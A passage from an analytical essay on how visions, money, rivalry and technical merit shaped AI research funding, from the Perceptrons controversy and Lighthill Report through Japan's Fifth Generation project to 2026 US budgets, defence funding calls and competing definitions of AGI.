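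In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official history resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which had acquired its own institutions, leading figures and system for distributing resources. In that history, Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that the field had to abandon them. Researchers at the time drew different conclusions from the same theorems. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history again.

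Olazaran's argument is convincing about the story but less so about the funding. His thesis adopts a rule from the sociology of science that technical superiority is the result of winning a controversy, so it can't explain the victory. The rule is a useful precaution for historians, who know how things turned out, but it excludes a possible explanation in advance. Nobody at Stanford or in Rosenblatt's group could train several layers effectively, which gave funders a good reason to hesitate in 1965, regardless of who was winning the argument.

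The size of the promises also does not easily explain the outcome, because symbolic AI researchers made equally large ones. According to Technology's Stories, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that predictions by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, were "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they wanted to alert intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away. Their promises succeeded with the newly formed Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA).

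ARPA was a much richer patron than the Navy. Its computing and behavioural-science programmes had about $11 million in 1962, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an unsigned online history. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, an ONR director, on how far ARPA's support for symbolic AI exceeded the Navy's support for Rosenblatt. Jon Guice's 1998 study of the controversy also gave ARPA a central part. ARPA's programme managers backed people they trusted, as Licklider preferred to do, and those people believed in symbolic AI, so the managers did not need to reject neural networks. A graduate student choosing a subject in 1965 could see that the symbolic AI laboratories had the computers.

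### Lighthill's survey

Britain's turn against AI is better documented. The Science Research Council (SRC), which funded much of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh were also pressing for a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most American AI groups used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he had no background in AI. He later claimed £491.40 for 39 days' work.

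The council published his survey with four replies in 1973, in a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into three categories:

| Category | Aim | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Replace people at a particular task | Reading print, recognising speech, working out chemical structures | Some respectable results, less than people had hoped |
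| B, "bridge" or building robots | Imitate human abilities in general, and link the other two categories | Hand-eye robots, chess, programs that stack toy blocks | Failing |
| C, computer-based study of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Some respectable results, mostly for psychology |

Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each of ten steps, it faces ten billion possible sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. Programs could handle this growth only when people had built in detailed knowledge of the problem, as chess programmers did. Even then, Lighthill wrote, the best chess programs played like county club players. So a general method that would work across many problems seemed no closer than before.

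If robot research was failing to connect automation with brain modelling, as Lighthill argued, there was no single field called AI to fund. Automation belonged with engineering, and brain modelling belonged with psychology and neurobiology. Lighthill expected the two to drift apart over the next 25 years.

He also gave a reason for airing the disagreement in public. He thought scientists in countries where military agencies paid for AI tended to avoid disagreeing in public in the hope of increasing the total funding, and that a poorer country such as Britain couldn't afford to distribute money with so little discussion. As an example of the practical work he favoured, he cited the Japanese government's recently announced £40 million programme to automate factory assembly, which had not yet produced results.

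### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research. It aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and the other two categories depended on it for ideas, programming languages and trained people. Lighthill had speculated that male robot-builders were compensating for being unable to give birth, which Sutherland thought was irrelevant to the quality of their work. But Sutherland conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that there were too few first-class researchers to justify spending, say, £1 million at once.

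Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft and birds are linked by aerodynamics, not by the building of wind tunnels, and he argued that robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but hadn't asked for their opinions. John McCarthy wrote that if one took the three categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

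The other two replies were kinder. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value was in setting new standards of precision for theories of the mind. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He thought declaring AI a bad thing and giving it privileged access to money would be equally disastrous, because the term was too vague to have a policy about.

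### What the archives add

Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that he had believed throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, and thought of applied mathematics in the same way. General-purpose robots were bound to do badly by that standard. Agar also found that the report was less independent than it looked, since the council had steered Lighthill before he began. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about cost.

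In a report to the council in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge with a question mark between them. Lighthill's picture is so similar that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose work he was criticising.

This does not prove that the council had already decided on cuts and wanted a respected scientist to justify them. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the council's own panel on long-range computing research had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Still, the online introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, among British academics and at the council, that lasted almost a decade. Robotics and language processing, when studied for their own sake, lost the most. Lighthill still approved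 of automation and brain modelling, but if Sutherland was right, they also lost a supply of trained people.

Personal and local quarrels made the field easier to attack. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who wrote that AI's publicity and its freedom from teaching had annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote with satisfaction that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines", although the report's subject was the combinatorial explosion.

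Lighthill reported a consensus that no general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He was less accurate about specific tasks. He wrote that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that handwriting seemed completely out of reach. Statistical models won DARPA's speech contests fifteen years later, and programs now read handwritten digits almost perfectly. Both successes came from learning from data, which he had thought feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the spoken digits. A council that followed his advice exactly would have funded the right applications but probably not the methods that later succeeded.

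### Japan announces a future

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers to an international conference in Tokyo. Earlier generations had used valves, transistors and successive kinds of chip. The new machines would store knowledge, draw inferences from it and talk with people in ordinary language. Engineers would build them from many processors working in parallel and program them in formal logic, so the plan was a large bet on symbolic AI. An institute for the project opened in Tokyo in 1982 with a ten-year programme. The government spent about ¥54 billion on it, or roughly $400 million.

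The plan also had a national purpose. Japan had a reputation for improving other countries' inventions, and the ministry wanted Japan to lead. The plan had an institute, a budget and a public launch, so it meets several of Jasanoff's conditions for a sociotechnical imaginary. It is harder to say whether the Japanese public shared the vision.

Britain responded within months. The government appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which reported in 1982. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with about £350 million over five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered AI, chips, software engineering and interface design. The AI part came out of a research council meeting in September 1982 on "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", a name that avoided the term "artificial intelligence", which Lighthill had made unfashionable. Needham had sided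 with Lighthill nine years earlier, but in October he and a colleague recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Agar quotes Lighthill's annoyed response that such people wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences at the expense of British industry.

In the United States, DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Gwern, an independent writer who reviewed a history of the programme, says that its funding was added to the agency's existing funding, and that its backers lobbied Congress for the money by invoking the threat from Japan.

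Funders changed their budgets in response to a rival's vision of the future before it had produced any results. The Tokyo institute had barely opened when Alvey's committee reported, and nobody could have known whether logic programming on parallel machines would work. Of the three cases, this is the clearest evidence that visions shape funding, because funders could not simply have been following a method already shown to work.

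On a less dramatic reading, the fear of falling behind Japan raised total funding, but existing ambitions mostly determined how it was divided. Japanese companies were already taking the memory-chip market from American ones, so officials had evidence that Japan was a serious competitor, even if they had none about its new computers. The foreign programmes did not copy Japan's technical plan. DARPA chose military problems, and Britain spread its money over most of computing. People who already wanted funds for chips, robots or expert systems could cite Japan to support their case. STS scholars call this enlistment, in which funders and researchers each draw the other into their own aims.

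This gives imaginaries a smaller role than a believer in them might want, but they still mattered. Lobbyists could use Japan as an argument only because members of Congress found the threat credible. Ten years earlier, Lighthill had used a different Japanese announcement to argue for the opposite policy, automation without general AI. Both arguments rested on Japan's plans, and which research they supported depended on which plan people happened to be looking at.

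The machines mostly disappointed. Japan's institute built working parallel computers, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted the parallel ones. Gwern argues that the American projects failed because expert systems, autonomous robots and gallium arsenide chips were too hard, didn't work, or needed more computing power than anyone had, and that personalities and office politics had little to do with it. Funders can fool themselves about many things, but it's "harder to fake a robot not running into trees". This seems right about why the projects failed, but it doesn't explain why people chose them over others in 1983.

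### Were there AI winters?

People in AI call funding downturns "AI winters" and usually count two, in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. British researchers did lose support after 1973, and in the United States the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required military-funded research to relate more closely to military needs.

Galanos objects to the term "AI winter" for two reasons. First, AI is a bundle of techniques and applications, many of which kept developing while confidence and funding were low, and the later revival depended on that work. Second, the metaphor suggests that downturns recur like seasons, although each had its own causes. Galanos prefers to say that hype migrates from one social group to another, often because researchers rename what they do.

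The three cases give the first objection considerable support. Widrow's group applied neural-network techniques to antennas and filters, where they succeeded without being called AI. British researchers regained funding under the heading of knowledge-based systems. But the continued use of a technique under another name can hide the fact that researchers have stopped working on a problem. An engineer who adapts a learning rule to cancel noise on a telephone line is unlikely to also study how a machine could tell a figure from its background.

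The term "AI winter" also hides the fact that some parts of the field did well while others declined. In the late 1960s, neural network research struggled while symbolic AI prospered at MIT and Stanford. British AI shrank after 1973, but the American effort, which Michie put at twenty times the size or more, carried on. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s, just as the symbolic programmes of that decade were starting to disappoint. A researcher could have avoided most of the downturns by changing subject or country, and quite a few did.

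### Which explanation fits which case

No single explanation covers all three turns:

| | Perceptrons | Lighthill | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visions | Both sides made grand promises, so promises alone can't explain who won | A belief that research should serve practical problems shaped the verdict | Strong effect on the size of budgets abroad, weaker on their content |
| Money | ARPA's wealth favoured symbolic AI | The council worried about costs | Lobbyists used Japan to obtain funds |
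| Personal rivalry | Open and bitter, and partly about funding | Quarrels around Edinburgh made AI an easier target | Rivalry between nations mattered more |
| Technical merit | Real limits, but proved only for simple networks | Sound on general systems, poor on speech and handwriting | No results existed when budgets moved, and later results disappointed |

Lighthill's case gives the weakest support for imaginaries in the strict sense of visions that a society shares. His belief about what science is for was his own, and the council's guidance suggests only that some officials sympathized with it. It might be better to say that he and Michie had different ideas of what would count as success, and that the council had to choose one before it could interpret the evidence.

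Rivalry is easy to overrate because it makes the best stories, even in the perceptron case, where it looks most important. Minsky and Rosenblatt argued publicly at conferences for years. Without these arguments, Rosenblatt would still have had a machine whose 512 adjustable weights filled a room, and no good way to train a second layer.

Technical merit doesn't explain everything either, and the training problem is the best evidence of that. Rosenblatt listed the problem in 1962. Back-propagation, the method that made neural networks popular again in 1986, solves it by working out from the final error how much to adjust each weight in every layer. Its mathematics is mostly the chain rule of calculus, which was already well known. Researchers could have found the method without the faster chips needed to train large networks, but for most of those 24 years very few people had funding to look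 for it.

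## National visions of AI in public and military research budgets

In the early 1980s, British and American officials cited a Japanese plan to argue for more computing funding. Since 2017, many governments have published AI plans and repeatedly warned in them about falling behind other countries. These governments also control research budgets, so if shared visions steer research anywhere, the effect should be visible in what they fund.

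### Four strategies and one story

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They collected fourteen documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, that governments had officially published as AI strategies and that contained some policy measures. These range from China's 2017 development plan and Germany's 2018 national strategy to the summary of a White House summit with industry and a speech by French president Emmanuel Macron.

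They read everything once without regard to country and noted recurring themes. They then grouped the themes into building blocks, worked out how the blocks fit together as an argument, and examined the vision each country based on them. They didn't count anything, so another pair of readers might group the themes differently. They also focused on how governments argue and said little about funding.

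All four governments made much the same argument. They said that AI was about to transform society and that this was inevitable. Some leaders presented the change as a break with all previous history, others as the continuation of a glorious one. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, told the 2018 summit that American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases, and that machine learning now let Americans "take hold of the future". The governments also argued that other countries wanted the technology, so a country that fell behind would lose its prosperity and perhaps its security. The German government warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Each government said its country needed leadership because the outcome was uncertain, and offered to provide it.

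Bareis and Katzenbach find the ending somewhat inconsistent with the beginning, since leaders can hardly steer something unstoppable. But a minister can believe without contradiction that somebody will build AI whatever her country does and that her decisions will affect who profits from it, though she may be wrong.

The visions that followed from this common story were quite different. So were the financial promises in the strategies and the announcements around them:

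| Country | What AI is for | Money attached |
|---|---|---|
| China | Better living standards and social order, with systems that sense and forecast problems for the state | Targets for the industry's size (over 1 trillion yuan for core AI by 2030), with no overall research budget |
| United States | Growth and opportunity for American workers, through free enterprise | No new sum: a 2019 executive order told agencies to give AI priority within their budgets |
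| France | Human flourishing, especially in health care and clean transport, under moral control | €1.5 billion by 2022 |
| Germany | Stronger manufacturing ("AI made in Germany"), in line with constitutional values | €3 billion by 2025, raised to €5 billion in 2020 |

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring about the AI futures they envision by giving them "massive resources", and that a country may become locked into the path it chose. The funding commitments only partly support this. France and Germany promised specific amounts of public money, while China set industry targets and the United States changed priorities within existing budgets. Bareis and Katzenbach also do not trace any of the money to a laboratory. Lock-in is a plausible prediction, and one could test it by checking whether German AI grants went to manufacturing more often than French ones.

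A vision can also accommodate too many aims to guide anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence for economic competitiveness and Grand Challenges?*, Inga Ulnicane distinguishes two purposes that policy documents give for AI. The older is economic competitiveness, which officials tend to describe as a race, and the newer is helping with large social problems, such as disease and climate change. Ulnicane points out that putting growth first is also a choice of values, although people sometimes call only the second purpose value-driven and treat the first as merely technical.

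Ulnicane found that the documents usually present economic and social purposes side by side and imply that one technology will serve both equally, without examining what to do when they conflict. A funder with one grant left may have to choose between a program that helps a drug company find a profitable medicine and one that helps a health service use fewer medicines. Both may count as "AI for health", and the strategy gives no reason to prefer either. Ulnicane also questions the urgency in these documents, one of which warned that European industry "cannot miss the train". She asks where the industry wants to go and why it can't take another train.

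### The Genesis Mission

Finding out whether a national vision of AI had any effect requires examining a particular budget. The American budgets of 2025 and 2026 are a good test case because the president has made AI a national priority and the figures are public.

Research budgets are also easy to misread. When Congress authorises spending, it sets a ceiling but provides no money. Each year the president sends Congress a request. Congress then appropriates the actual money, sometimes ignoring the request, and the agency divides what it gets among its programmes. The amounts can differ greatly from one stage to the next. Joel Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a series of commentaries on American science policy, recalls that a 2022 law authorised $17.8 billion in 2026 for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research outside medicine. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion,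 less than half.

If an AI vision caused a budget change, the vision should have come before the change, and the money should have moved towards AI. If the change was already under way, or would have looked the same without AI, the vision probably served to justify it.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He directed the Department of Energy, which runs seventeen national laboratories, to connect the country's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data in a single platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, traces the mission's first funding to a law passed in July 2025. Congress gave the department $150 million to organise scientific data for use by AI, and gave its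 nuclear security agency $115 million to use AI to speed up its work. The mission could not have influenced Congress, because it did not exist until four months later, though the president's wider ambition for American leadership in AI could have, since he had signed an order on it in January 2025.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), released in July 2026, describes commitments from more than fifteen agencies. Companies and other partners promised over $800 million more, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). Kratsios, by then the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the federal money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. At the same hearing, he said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed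 scientific research*.

Some of the $5 billion is likely to be existing money that has been relabeled. The commitments include datasets and facilities as well as grants. Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, wrote in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* that the agency could contribute through its "longstanding investments" in AI research and computing. Even if agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, it would be about 2.5% of the roughly $200 billion the federal government spends on research and development annually.

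The call for proposals is better evidence that Genesis changed something, because its influence reaches well beyond the teams that won funding. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Thousands of unsuccessful teams still spent weeks thinking about how AI might fit their chemistry or fusion research, and some will presumably submit a version of the idea elsewhere.

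There was good evidence for the government's decision to back AI for science. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had already transformed molecular biology. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how the model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in a few hours a problem he had worked on for several weeks. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Results like these might have led a funder with no grand vision to open a competition, but they don't explain as easily why the competition had to secure American dominance.

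### A golden age on half the money

The day before the White House announced the $5 billion, Kratsios published his report *Science: A New Golden Age*. The president had requested it in a letter modelled on Franklin Roosevelt's to Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report led to the creation of NSF. Kratsios (2026) appeals to a glorious past, as he did in 2018, this time citing polio, the Moon landings and the human genome.

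Most of his reasons for reform are unrelated to AI. He argues that scientific productivity has slowed even though budgets have grown, that researchers spend nearly half their working hours on paperwork, and that deciding by consensus leads review panels to reject unusual ideas. He also notes that companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together, and thinks the federal role should change accordingly. Only the last of his four goals is to prepare research for AI. Someone who expected nothing from AI could still support quicker grants, or the "golden ticket" that lets one reviewer save a proposal the others dislike.

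Agencies had 90 days to submit a plan for carrying out the report and had to build its guidance into their 2028 budget proposals, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science* (2026). In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) told researchers in September that NSF's direction was consistent with the report. He promised grants of five years or more for ambitious questions, short grants with quick decisions for exploratory work, and prizes and milestone-based funding for goals that NSF chooses. For those goals, he wrote, NSF would specify the objective and "never the method". Researchers may welcome that freedom, but NSF would still make the most important decision for the research agenda by choosing the objective.

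The vision is therefore reaching institutions, which is one of Jasanoff's conditions for an imaginary. It is doubtful that scientists share it. Thousands have objected to a related proposal that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which projects get federal money. Kratsios defended the change by pointing to a decline in groundbreaking proposals.

The president had already sent Congress his 2027 budget request in April. The table compares it with what Congress appropriated for 2026. The table also covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, including tests for AI systems.

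| Budget line | Appropriated or allotted, 2026 | Requested, 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $8,750 million | $3,963 million | −55% |
| NSF, science education | $938 million | $428 million | −54% |
| NSF, AI research | No comparable figure (about $960 million in 2025) | $655 million | −32% on 2025 |
| NIST, total | $1,847 million | $854 million | −54% |
| NIST, AI | $56 million | $73 million | +30% |
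| NIST, quantum technology | $90 million | $62 million | −31% |
| NIST, help for small manufacturers | $175 million | $0 | −100% |

About two thirds of the fall at NIST comes from the end of one-off projects that Congress had added, but that doesn't explain the fall at NSF. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that NSF would make 2,100 research grants under the request, compared with 5,800 in 2025. It would abolish its social sciences directorate and cut its computing directorate by 63%. NSF expects that 7% of proposals would succeed, down from 18%. Kratsios wants scientists to be able to say in ten years that they are free to pursue questions they couldn't pursue before, but the lower success rate seems unlikely to help.

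The AI vision didn't cause the overall cut. The president had requested almost the same total, $3.9 billion, a year earlier, before Genesis, and Congress refused. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) labels AI a "Frontier Initiative" but would still cut its funding by about a third. AI's share of NSF's budget would grow from about 11% in 2025 to 17%, because nearly everything else would lose more. AI's special status may have protected it, but that status also came before Genesis, since NSF had requested $655.2 million for AI for 2026, the same amount as for 2027.

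The older request would have raised the AI total by only 3% over 2024, but it would have moved money between directorates. AI spending in computing would have fallen from $342 million to $285 million, while in biology it would have risen from $20 million to $50 million and in geosciences from $2 million to $24 million. That looks like a shift from research on AI to research that uses AI, which was later the whole idea of Genesis. There would have been less money for computer scientists studying how networks reason and more for biologists training networks on cell images. A vision of "AI for science" should have this kind of effect, although the shift could equally reflect AI tools becoming more useful to biologists.

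The NIST increase fits the vision of AI dominance most closely. NIST's budget justification ties it directly to the president's AI Action Plan, and funding for quantum technology and biotechnology falls in the same programme. Most of the increase would go to a centre that evaluates the abilities and weaknesses of American and foreign AI systems. The vision probably did shape this budget line, but the increase is only $17 million, and a government that did not seek dominance would also want to know what the latest models can do.

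Larger sums are harder to confirm. An unsigned newsletter, *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, says that the Department of Energy's science office would lose 13% of its budget overall but gain a new office for AI and quantum research, with $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers. If Congress approved the request, AI would clearly gain funding while other research in the science office lost it.

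### One directorate up, six down

NSF's use of its 2026 appropriation is more informative than any budget request because Congress had actually provided the money. NSF's research account received $7,176.5 million, the same amount as in 2024, but NSF divided it quite differently.

Joel Widder compared the two years and found that the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which NSF set up in 2022 to turn research into products, grew 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six traditional research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. The social sciences fell by 40%, biology by 27%, geosciences by 22% and engineering by 17%. All six directorates fell more than 5% below their 2024 levels, although Congress had said that no directorate should.

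The figures don't support the idea that AI is crowding out the rest of science. TIP's gain of $283 million equals only about a third of what the others lost, and most of the remainder went to polar programmes, administration and activities that cut across NSF. TIP also funds much besides AI. By law, 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses, and it began as a home for existing programmes that help researchers start companies. NSF's plan for 2024 gave TIP $72 million for AI, about 12% of TIP's budget. The plan gave computing nearly five times as much for AI, yet computing is one of the six areas that lost money.

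TIP's growth more likely reflects an older vision of turning American discoveries into American products before a rival does. AI is part of that vision, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* records that the president's 2026 request prioritized AI, quantum research and TIP together. But the law that promised TIP $20 billion dates from August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. NSF hasn't given an explanation, but Widder also cites reports in the journal *Science* that NSF staff suspected the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative for independent research teams.

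The government has also been inconsistent about TIP. The Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) lists a 2027 request of $350 million for TIP, less than 40% of what NSF gave it in 2026. It is hard to explain both decisions by a single vision of the future.

### Where is the climate?

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, criticises Genesis in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) for covering energy, materials, biology and defence but not climate science. He considers the omission deliberate, because the same administration has downgraded climate research and turned the Department of Energy away from it. He adds that AI data centres use a great deal of energy, so Genesis neglects the science most relevant to its own side effects.

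The White House list of July 2026 supports his point about the omission, since none of its eighteen challenges, which range from childhood cancer to nuclear forensics, is about the climate. Some climate research might still fit under the list. One challenge has NASA and the Department of Energy applying AI to more than 150 petabytes of space data, including Earth science observations, and the interior secretary mentioned better forecasts of water supplies.

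In the announcement, the government justified the challenges it chose by their benefits for health, affordable energy, industry and security. It also said that AI could help agencies achieve breakthroughs that none could manage alone. It didn't discuss climate, so its reasons for leaving it out have to be inferred. Budget requests support the same explanation as Jeannot. The president's 2026 request would have cut NSF's part of a federal programme on global environmental change by 97%, and the 2027 request doesn't mention that programme. Since the proposed cut came before Genesis, the government most likely left climate out because of its view of climate research, and its vision of AI didn't change that.

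Jeannot worries more about what happens later. He argues that once most science runs on such a platform, questions outside its agenda become slower to answer and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids them. Joly describes the same process for genetically modified crops, but it seems less certain for this platform. A supercomputer can run a climate model as easily as a model of an alloy, so a later government could add the missing climate challenge, though it would have more trouble bringing back climate scientists who had left the profession in the meantime.

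The European Union has a comparable programme with different priorities. The European Commission, which also worries about falling behind, published its own strategy for AI in science in October 2025, about seven weeks before Trump's order. The strategy set aside €600 million to give researchers more computing power and €58 million for research networks and doctoral training. It also aimed to double the AI spending of Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme, to more than €3 billion a year. Horizon Europe funds only civil research, and 35% of its budget is supposed to serve climate goals, whereas three of the eighteen Genesis challenges concern nuclear weapons or nuclear materials.

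This resembles what Bareis and Katzenbach found: countries share a story about competition but give it different national content. But much of that content is older than the AI visions. The Department of Energy was responsible for nuclear weapons long before anyone proposed Genesis, and the European rules on civil research and climate spending were in place by 2021. An agency that receives new money for AI will often spend it on problems it was already working on.

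### How a defence call enlists researchers

Military agencies are the clearest case of funders with their own problems to solve. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the US Department of Defense presents those problems to university researchers in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They started with 46,175 funding calls issued on the government's public grants website between late 2007 and late 2023. Of the 9,292 from the department, they kept the 7,187 in PDF format. They built a search engine for the collection, used software to find regularly reissued calls, and sorted passages by topic. Then they read selected calls closely.

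They call the relationship they found "mutual enlistment". The department recruits researchers to military aims, and researchers recruit the department to their own favourite methods. This is a version of what the French sociologist Michel Callon called enrolment, in which people define a problem so that others have a role in solving it.

The phrase "basic research" links the two sides. The department defines it as study aimed at greater knowledge without specific applications in mind, but applicants can learn from some of its calls which uses to mention. A 2024 call for its Vannevar Bush fellowships quotes the definition and invites ambitious "blue sky" research, but it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs and lists training students for the defence workforce among its aims. Another basic-research call, for historically Black colleges, suggests that work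 on laser sensing could help direct artillery.

Researchers get a lot in return. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI, receives 42% of its research funding from the department. Researchers can usually publish their results and continue with questions they already found interesting. The "basic research" label also gives them what Widder and colleagues call "moral wiggle room", because they needn't think of themselves as working on weapons. They also influence later calls. Techniques such as generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images and other data, appeared in the calls shortly after they became popular in universities.

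Over time, AI spread into other subjects in the calls. In 2016 the neuroscience part of the fellowship programme covered ways to help soldiers cope with lack of sleep and too much information, and devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years most of it concerned what the brain could teach AI researchers, and the devices were now supposed to connect soldiers to AI systems. Neuroscientists who wanted to study recovery from injury lost a funder, although no official announced that the problem had become less important.

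Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring formula, "one small problem". The funder praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to close the gap. This presents previous spending as worthwhile and more spending as necessary. The formula renews the kind of promise van Lente describes, but an honest research programme would proceed the same way, since most methods work in some conditions before they work in all of them. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the gaps closed.

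The timing of the department's calls for proposals suggests that a vision of AI may have changed what it wanted to fund. In 2017 and 2018 the department criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and several calls excluded proposals that used it. By 2020 and 2021 the department treated the arrival of deep learning as inevitable, while still listing its weaknesses. In one call it predicted without evidence that autonomous systems would carry out many cybersecurity tasks within ten years. Widder and colleagues see little public military success that could explain the change. But deep learning was improving quickly outside the military, and the prediction about cybersecurity looks much better now than it did then, so officials may have been responding to technical progress as well as fashion.

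DARPA also supported some unfashionable research. In 2010 it asked for a camera that would recognise actions such as a person leaving a building, combine what it learned from images with explicit symbols, and explain its reasoning by showing the relevant video. In 2022, at the height of enthusiasm for neural networks, it published two more calls for research combining learning with symbolic methods. It wanted systems that commanders could trust, which accuracy alone wouldn't provide. This gave researchers a reason to work on problems other than raising benchmark scores, which most of the field was competing on.

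### The case for military patience

Defenders of military funding can also cite DARPA's early "patient money" and the Navy's support for Rosenblatt's perceptron. In the late 1940s, before the NSF existed, the Office of Naval Research was the main federal supporter of university science, including a good deal of pure mathematics. Some military programmes, such as Strategic Computing in the 1980s, were closely tied to weapons, but many were not. A civilian agency that has to show economic benefits within two years may well give researchers less freedom than a military funder trying to avoid surprises over the next twenty.

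The wording of funding calls may exaggerate how much the military steers research. DARPA staff once wrote paragraphs on military value on researchers' behalf, and today's references to the battlefield may be a similar formality. Widder and colleagues present their reading of the calls as indicative and acknowledge that studying the awarded contracts would deepen it. They didn't compare what researchers proposed, or later did, with what those researchers would have done with other funding.

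The department's funding is also uneven. Basic research receives less than 2.5% of what it spends on research and development. The department makes only a small share of federal AI grants, but a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon would find its funding hard to avoid.

A funder can enlist researchers without controlling each project. It can let them choose their methods and still decide which settings they have in mind, which students they train and whom they meet at conferences. An American colleague of our computer scientist could probably get DARPA interested in triage rules that people can read and question, but she would have to design them for army medics instead of hospital nurses.

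## General AI as a goal and as a danger

Military funders usually have particular users in mind, such as army medics. The leading AI companies are instead pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no particular user and would be able to do the thinking in nearly every job. Some people pay for research that might bring AGI about, others pay for research that might prevent a catastrophe they fear it could cause, and several companies fund both.

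AGI fits Jasanoff's definition of a sociotechnical imaginary better than most company visions do. OpenAI put the goal in its charter in 2018, company leaders describe the future it would bring in public essays, and many people outside the companies plan around it. Even many of those who want to stop AGI accept that somebody could build it soon, but they don't share the companies' imaginary because they don't want that future. The people who do want AGI use the term for several different goals.

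### What would count as AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, discuss several rival definitions. Each would give a laboratory reasons to work on different problems:

| Definition | What counts as success | Problems it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Programming, office work and other tasks that employers pay for |
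| OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft | Systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits | Popular products and cheaper ways of running them |
| François Chollet's | Nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI | Learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles |
| "Universal intelligence", from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) | A score with no finishing line, for earning rewards in all kinds of environments | Theories of learning, and programs that cope with the unfamiliar |

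The differences could be large in practice. A free program that taught every child to read might count for a lot under the charter, because teaching is valuable work, but it would add nothing to the $100 billion.

Universal intelligence is the only one of the four with a formula:

score of π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the program under test, and an environment μ is any situation a computer could simulate. V is the total reward π can expect to earn there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A game with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million. A hospital ward would need an enormously long description, so its weight is practically zero. This weighting may be sensible for a general theory of learning, but a health service would want nearly the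 opposite.

### Six traps

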